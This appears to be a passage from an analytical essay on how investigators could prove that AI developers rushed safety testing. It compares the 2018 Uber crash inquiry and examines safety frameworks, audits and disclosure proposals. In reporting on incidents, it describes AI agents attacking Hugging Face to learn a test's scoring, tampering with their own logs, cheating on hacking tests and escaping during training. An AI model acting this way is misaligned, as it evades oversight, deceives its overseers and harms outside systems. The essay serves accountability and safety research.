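OpenAI's record came out in all these ways, through its board crisis, Musk's lawsuit and the many safety researchers who resigned and then spoke out. ChatGPT also made the company famous, which gave reporters more reason to seek out its former employees than those of a lesser-known lab.

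New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta was narrower than Musk's. It was about harm to children, so the state's lawyers had little reason to request the test schedule for a new Llama model. If Meta shortened such a schedule, the case would probably not reveal it.

Staff at these companies have other reasons to stay quiet. Someone who worries about a product at Google or Microsoft can often move to another team instead of resigning. Many people joined Anthropic because they thought it was safer than its rivals, and they may hesitate to damage it. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce those promises against people with safety concerns.

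A lack of insider accusations is weaker evidence of good behaviour at a company whose insiders rarely speak publicly. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that if a firm habitually put its launch dates first, the chance that the public would have heard about it from insiders by now would be 80 per cent at OpenAI and 20 per cent at a quieter company. Without the habit, the chance of similar accusations would be 20 per cent at OpenAI and 5 per cent at the quieter company. Silence about OpenAI would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, and would be fairly good evidence that it had behaved well. Silence about the quieter company would have a ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, which would hardly change the odds. The real difference between the companies is probably large too.

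Counting published incidents would make companies that look for their own failures and publish them seem worse than companies that don't. Anthropic found its January incident because it went back through its records, and a rival that never searched would have nothing to disclose.

The evidence about Anthropic may soon improve. Because it is a listed company, shareholders who believe it misled them about its safety practices can sue, and discovery could then force it to hand over test plans and release schedules. Federal law also forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud. This now protects a tester who reports a belief that the company told investors something false about its safety tests, even if the tests themselves broke no law.

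## How far methods from older industries apply to AI firms

Lawyers who obtain an AI company's test plans and release schedules will still have to decide what those documents prove. Investigators of the shuttle, aircraft and car cases could usually compare a physical part with its specification. They also had a fixed launch or delivery date, records that the firm had to keep, legal power to demand those records, and deaths that nobody disputed. These conditions hold only partly for AI firms. The closest precedent is a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving car that Uber was testing, because the car's software relied on machine learning and was still being developed.

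### Uber's test car

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving division, e-mailed executives and company lawyers that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" (SiliconANGLE, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*, 2018). He proposed putting a second employee back in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018) and complained that the company had not promptly investigated several accidents (Smart Cities Dive). Five days later, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Information, a technology news site, published the e-mail that December after checking its claims with current and former employees (Corbett, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented,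 Says Former Manager*, 2018).

The e-mail shows that Miller recommended a relevant precaution to people who could order it. But they had only five days to act, so the earlier accident reports would be better evidence of how long the company had known about the danger.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, can subpoena witnesses and documents. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the car's sensor data, driver-facing video, company records and interviews. The driver told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no such use, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The board also learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving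 mode, although Arizona's officials had collected no safety data from such companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed other contributing factors, including Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all of these to an "inadequate safety culture". Claims about culture are usually hard to check, but the board supported this one with specific facts. Uber's division had no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. Its cameras could record drivers using their phones, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

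The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). But none of the report's 19 findings mentions a deadline. The best evidence about pace is Uber's explanation for reducing the crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had simplified the work and that the smaller crew let it run more test cars. The New York Times reported after the crash that the division hoped to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018. An investigator would need the original proposal for the smaller crew and its author's reasons to connect the change with that goal. Uber put a second person back in each car when it resumed testing in December 2018, so the precaution was feasible.

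### Which conditions AI firms meet

| Condition | Uber's crash | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A defect with a specification | Partly, because the software was unfinished | Rarely for a model's behaviour, more often for the barriers around it |
| A fixed launch | No | Yes for major models, less so for updates and internal use |
| Records the firm must keep | Few | Some risk reports, but not every test plan |
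| An investigator with legal powers | Yes | Courts and regulators, but no accident board |
| An agreed measure of harm | Yes, a death | No |

General Motors could measure the force needed to turn an ignition switch and compare it with the specified force. No such number exists for a model's tendency to attack other systems, because the result depends on the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. But these were simulations without the usual safeguards, and specialists could reasonably disagree about how well they predict behaviour elsewhere. A manager who believes such a hazard is less serious may therefore be sincere.

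The barriers around a model are easier to specify. OpenAI's rules, published in November 2026, require a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The rules also require training to stop automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. An investigator can check a log to see whether both requirements were met.

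Fixed launch dates are less common in AI than in spaceflight because developers update their models so often. OpenAI says it uses tests that it can run quickly and repeatedly partly because its releases have become more frequent. Postponing one of many updates does little harm, so managers may never have to deny testers more time because of a release date. Instead, the standard test plan may gradually get shorter. In that case, an investigator should compare the plans for successive updates and ask who removed each test.

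AI systems also produce far more records than anyone can read. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for past incidents. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 40,000 working years to read them all. Random samples are likely to miss very rare events. If ten of those transcripts recorded a break-in, a random sample of a million would have about a 2 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

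Investigators therefore need AI tools to search the logs, but Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI called the tools used on the agents' records "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also tampered with the logs of their own actions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

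An accusation against managers depends mostly on e-mails, test plans and approvals, which are far less voluminous than the agents' logs. A few people could read all of these records for one launch. The logs matter most when a monitor raised an alarm and somebody dismissed it, and the record of the alarm should then show which transcripts to read.

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's agents by invitation and on the company's terms. Courts and state attorneys general can compel a firm to hand over documents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand them from providers of general-purpose models. But these authorities mainly look for breaches of the law. By contrast, US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, which may make companies more willing to cooperate with the board. An OpenAI manager who spoke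 frankly to METR would have no such protection.

People also disagree about how much harm is serious. California's SB 53 sets much lower thresholds than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which treats harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than either threshold requires, but it alarmed many people because of what more capable models might do. People who expect less of future models will see the attack as a less serious warning. An investigator can partly avoid this disagreement by using the severity rating that the firm's staff gave the problem at the time.

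### Training and testing schedules

Uber's car killed Herzberg during a test, before the company had a driverless service to launch. AI models can also do harm before release. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Chan says companies often run their most powerful models internally without key safeguards, but he does not blame this for any particular incident. Gioino reports that when Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

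An accusation that covers only release dates would miss many decisions about safety tests. Suppose an AI firm wants its engineers to start using a new model on 1 May to help them build the next one. The team checking the monitoring software asks for two more weeks, and a manager refuses because of that date. No customer is waiting for the model, but the firm has still cut safety work to keep to a schedule. The accusation should cover the dates of training runs, tests and internal deployment as well as public launches.

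The accuser must still name a date, because a claim that managers were in a hurry to build the next model is almost as hard to test as a claim about culture.

Cost and time are also harder to separate than they were at Ford. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a firm's chips were fully occupied, a job that took 100 days without monitoring would take about 120 with it. A manager who refuses the monitoring to save computing power may also be saving about 20 days, and the investigator would have to find out which mattered more to the manager.

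### Safety frameworks as a yardstick

Published safety frameworks make AI firms easier to judge in one respect than Uber was. Uber's division had no formal safety plan, so the NTSB measured it against a general model of safety management that began in aviation. That model calls for written policies, a way to manage risks, continual checks on whether precautions work, and good training and communication. An investigator of an AI developer can often check instead whether the firm followed its own safety rules.

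The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still leaves room for argument. In February 2026 critics said that OpenAI had omitted safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for hacking. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. The framework's list of required safeguards contains no such condition, but the description of the risk next to it does. The critics' reading is closer to the text, though OpenAI's may be closer to its purpose. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already qualified the same requirement with "probably", so the ambiguity existed before the dispute. Internal messages from before the model reached the High level would show how OpenAI's staff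 had understood the rule.

A clause in OpenAI's rules lets it relax its safeguards after a rival's risky release, but only if it confirms that release, announces the change publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are useful to an investigator because OpenAI could not rely on the clause if it relaxed its safeguards secretly. But the clause also makes competition a legitimate reason for weaker protection. If OpenAI used it to keep a launch date, an accuser might prove that the company knowingly cut safety work without proving that it broke its own rules.

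### The July 2026 threshold dispute

Days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, several safety specialists argued that the models had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models ...*). At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

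A model can reach the Critical level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many systems, as in the first three rows below, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack, as in the last row.

| Requirement | Evidence from the attack | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" | The agents found and used unknown flaws | These may not have included the most severe kind, such as control of an operating system's core |
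| "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | The agents broke into Hugging Face and compromised credentials on four other platforms | It is unclear how many of these systems were hardened or critical |
| No human intervention | The agents worked for days by themselves | Little |
| A novel attack on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal" | The agents chose to attack Hugging Face to learn how the test's scoring worked | OpenAI has not published the prompt, and people may disagree about what is novel |

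The last row is the critics' best argument, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But the prompt is missing, and if it gave detailed instructions on how to hack, the attack was less independent. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models at the Critical level. He also accepted that the phrase about severity left room for doubt, which makes his assessment more credible.

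OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said a review was under way. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company had rated previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not mention the research prototype that had led the attack. On 1 September, the company said that Astra, which had taken no part in the attack, was the first model it was designating as Critical. This implicitly rejects the critics' view, but those statements don't explain why the prototype fell short of the Critical threshold.

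A Critical rating would have required a halt. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. That was more than the High rating required, but it was not a complete halt. When the framework appeared, AI Lab Watch pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what protection a Critical model would need. If the company still had no such standard in July, a higher rating could have stopped the work for much longer.

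The same question arises for Astra. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was Critical, and paused only the work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown, but the word in the framework is "halt". OpenAI could reply that the rule covers models that have reached the threshold, not those that might have. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

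This order of events may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI said it had spent those weeks gathering evidence and running more tests. It would look much worse if the tests had been conclusive by mid-August and managers had delayed the rating until the safeguards were ready. The release was close, so they may have had a motive, but nobody has reported that the date influenced the rating. The dated test results and the Safety Advisory Group's advice on both models would help show which explanation is right.

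An investigator should also ask who did the rating. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Proposals for better evidence

METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of agent misbehaviour, and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origin of the behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones to establish the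 basic facts sooner.

Such investigations would explain the agents' behaviour better than they would explain the managers'. To judge an accusation about schedules, the researchers would also need permission to ask who approved the test, what warnings that person had received and when the results were due.

Investigations after an incident are also prone to hindsight bias. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits by outside experts, who would examine the models, internal deployment and how managers make safety decisions. The auditors could interview staff and see governance records and the allocation of computing power. With that access, they could have checked whether OpenAI was giving Jan Leike's team the computing power it had promised. Regular audits could also cover launches that nobody complained about, which would make it easier to tell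 whether a reported problem was part of a pattern or an isolated case.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. Auditors at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, rely heavily on information from the company. At the second level, which they recommend soon for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and depend less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a company might still be able to hide an embarrassing e-mail from its auditors.

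A third proposal is regular reporting on the models that companies use internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers disclose what these models can do, how long they work without human direction, and how staff have tested the safeguards. California and the EU's code of practice already require some reporting on internal use, but they don't specify the details. The proposed list omits the date a company had planned to start using a model and the tests that were unfinished on that day. Adding both would make the reports much more useful for judging claims that companies rushed.

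Companies have good reasons to worry about disclosing sensitive information. Figures on computing power could reveal their plans, and news that one company was using much more of it internally might make its rivals speed up. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries, sometimes after a delay, and giving the details to regulators or to auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. This argument is especially convincing for the test plan of a model that is already on sale, since rivals would learn little from the plan.

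But if the details stay secret, the public has to trust the auditors, whom the company may be paying. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to have other sources of funding. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the proposal.

Information about safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around them. But outsiders can find weaknesses the company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Giving more people access still increases the risk of a leak, so the company should put its rules for sharing information in writing. Clear rules would also protect the staff who deal with outsiders, as Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI suggests.

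Cost is a stronger objection to frequent testing than to better record-keeping, because complex evaluations need a lot of computing power and careful preparation, and there are too few qualified auditors. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They think this would add little work because developers already run many of the same tests before a release. Audits could also become a formality, so Brundage and colleagues want an independent body to supervise the auditors.

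Firms already write test plans and approvals, so keeping the most useful evidence about schedules should take very little extra work. At the hypothetical firm, an auditor could have received the four-week plan in April and the test log on 31 May. The auditor would have known about the 140 missing attacks before the launch, and weeks before a customer found that the model would attack a hospital.
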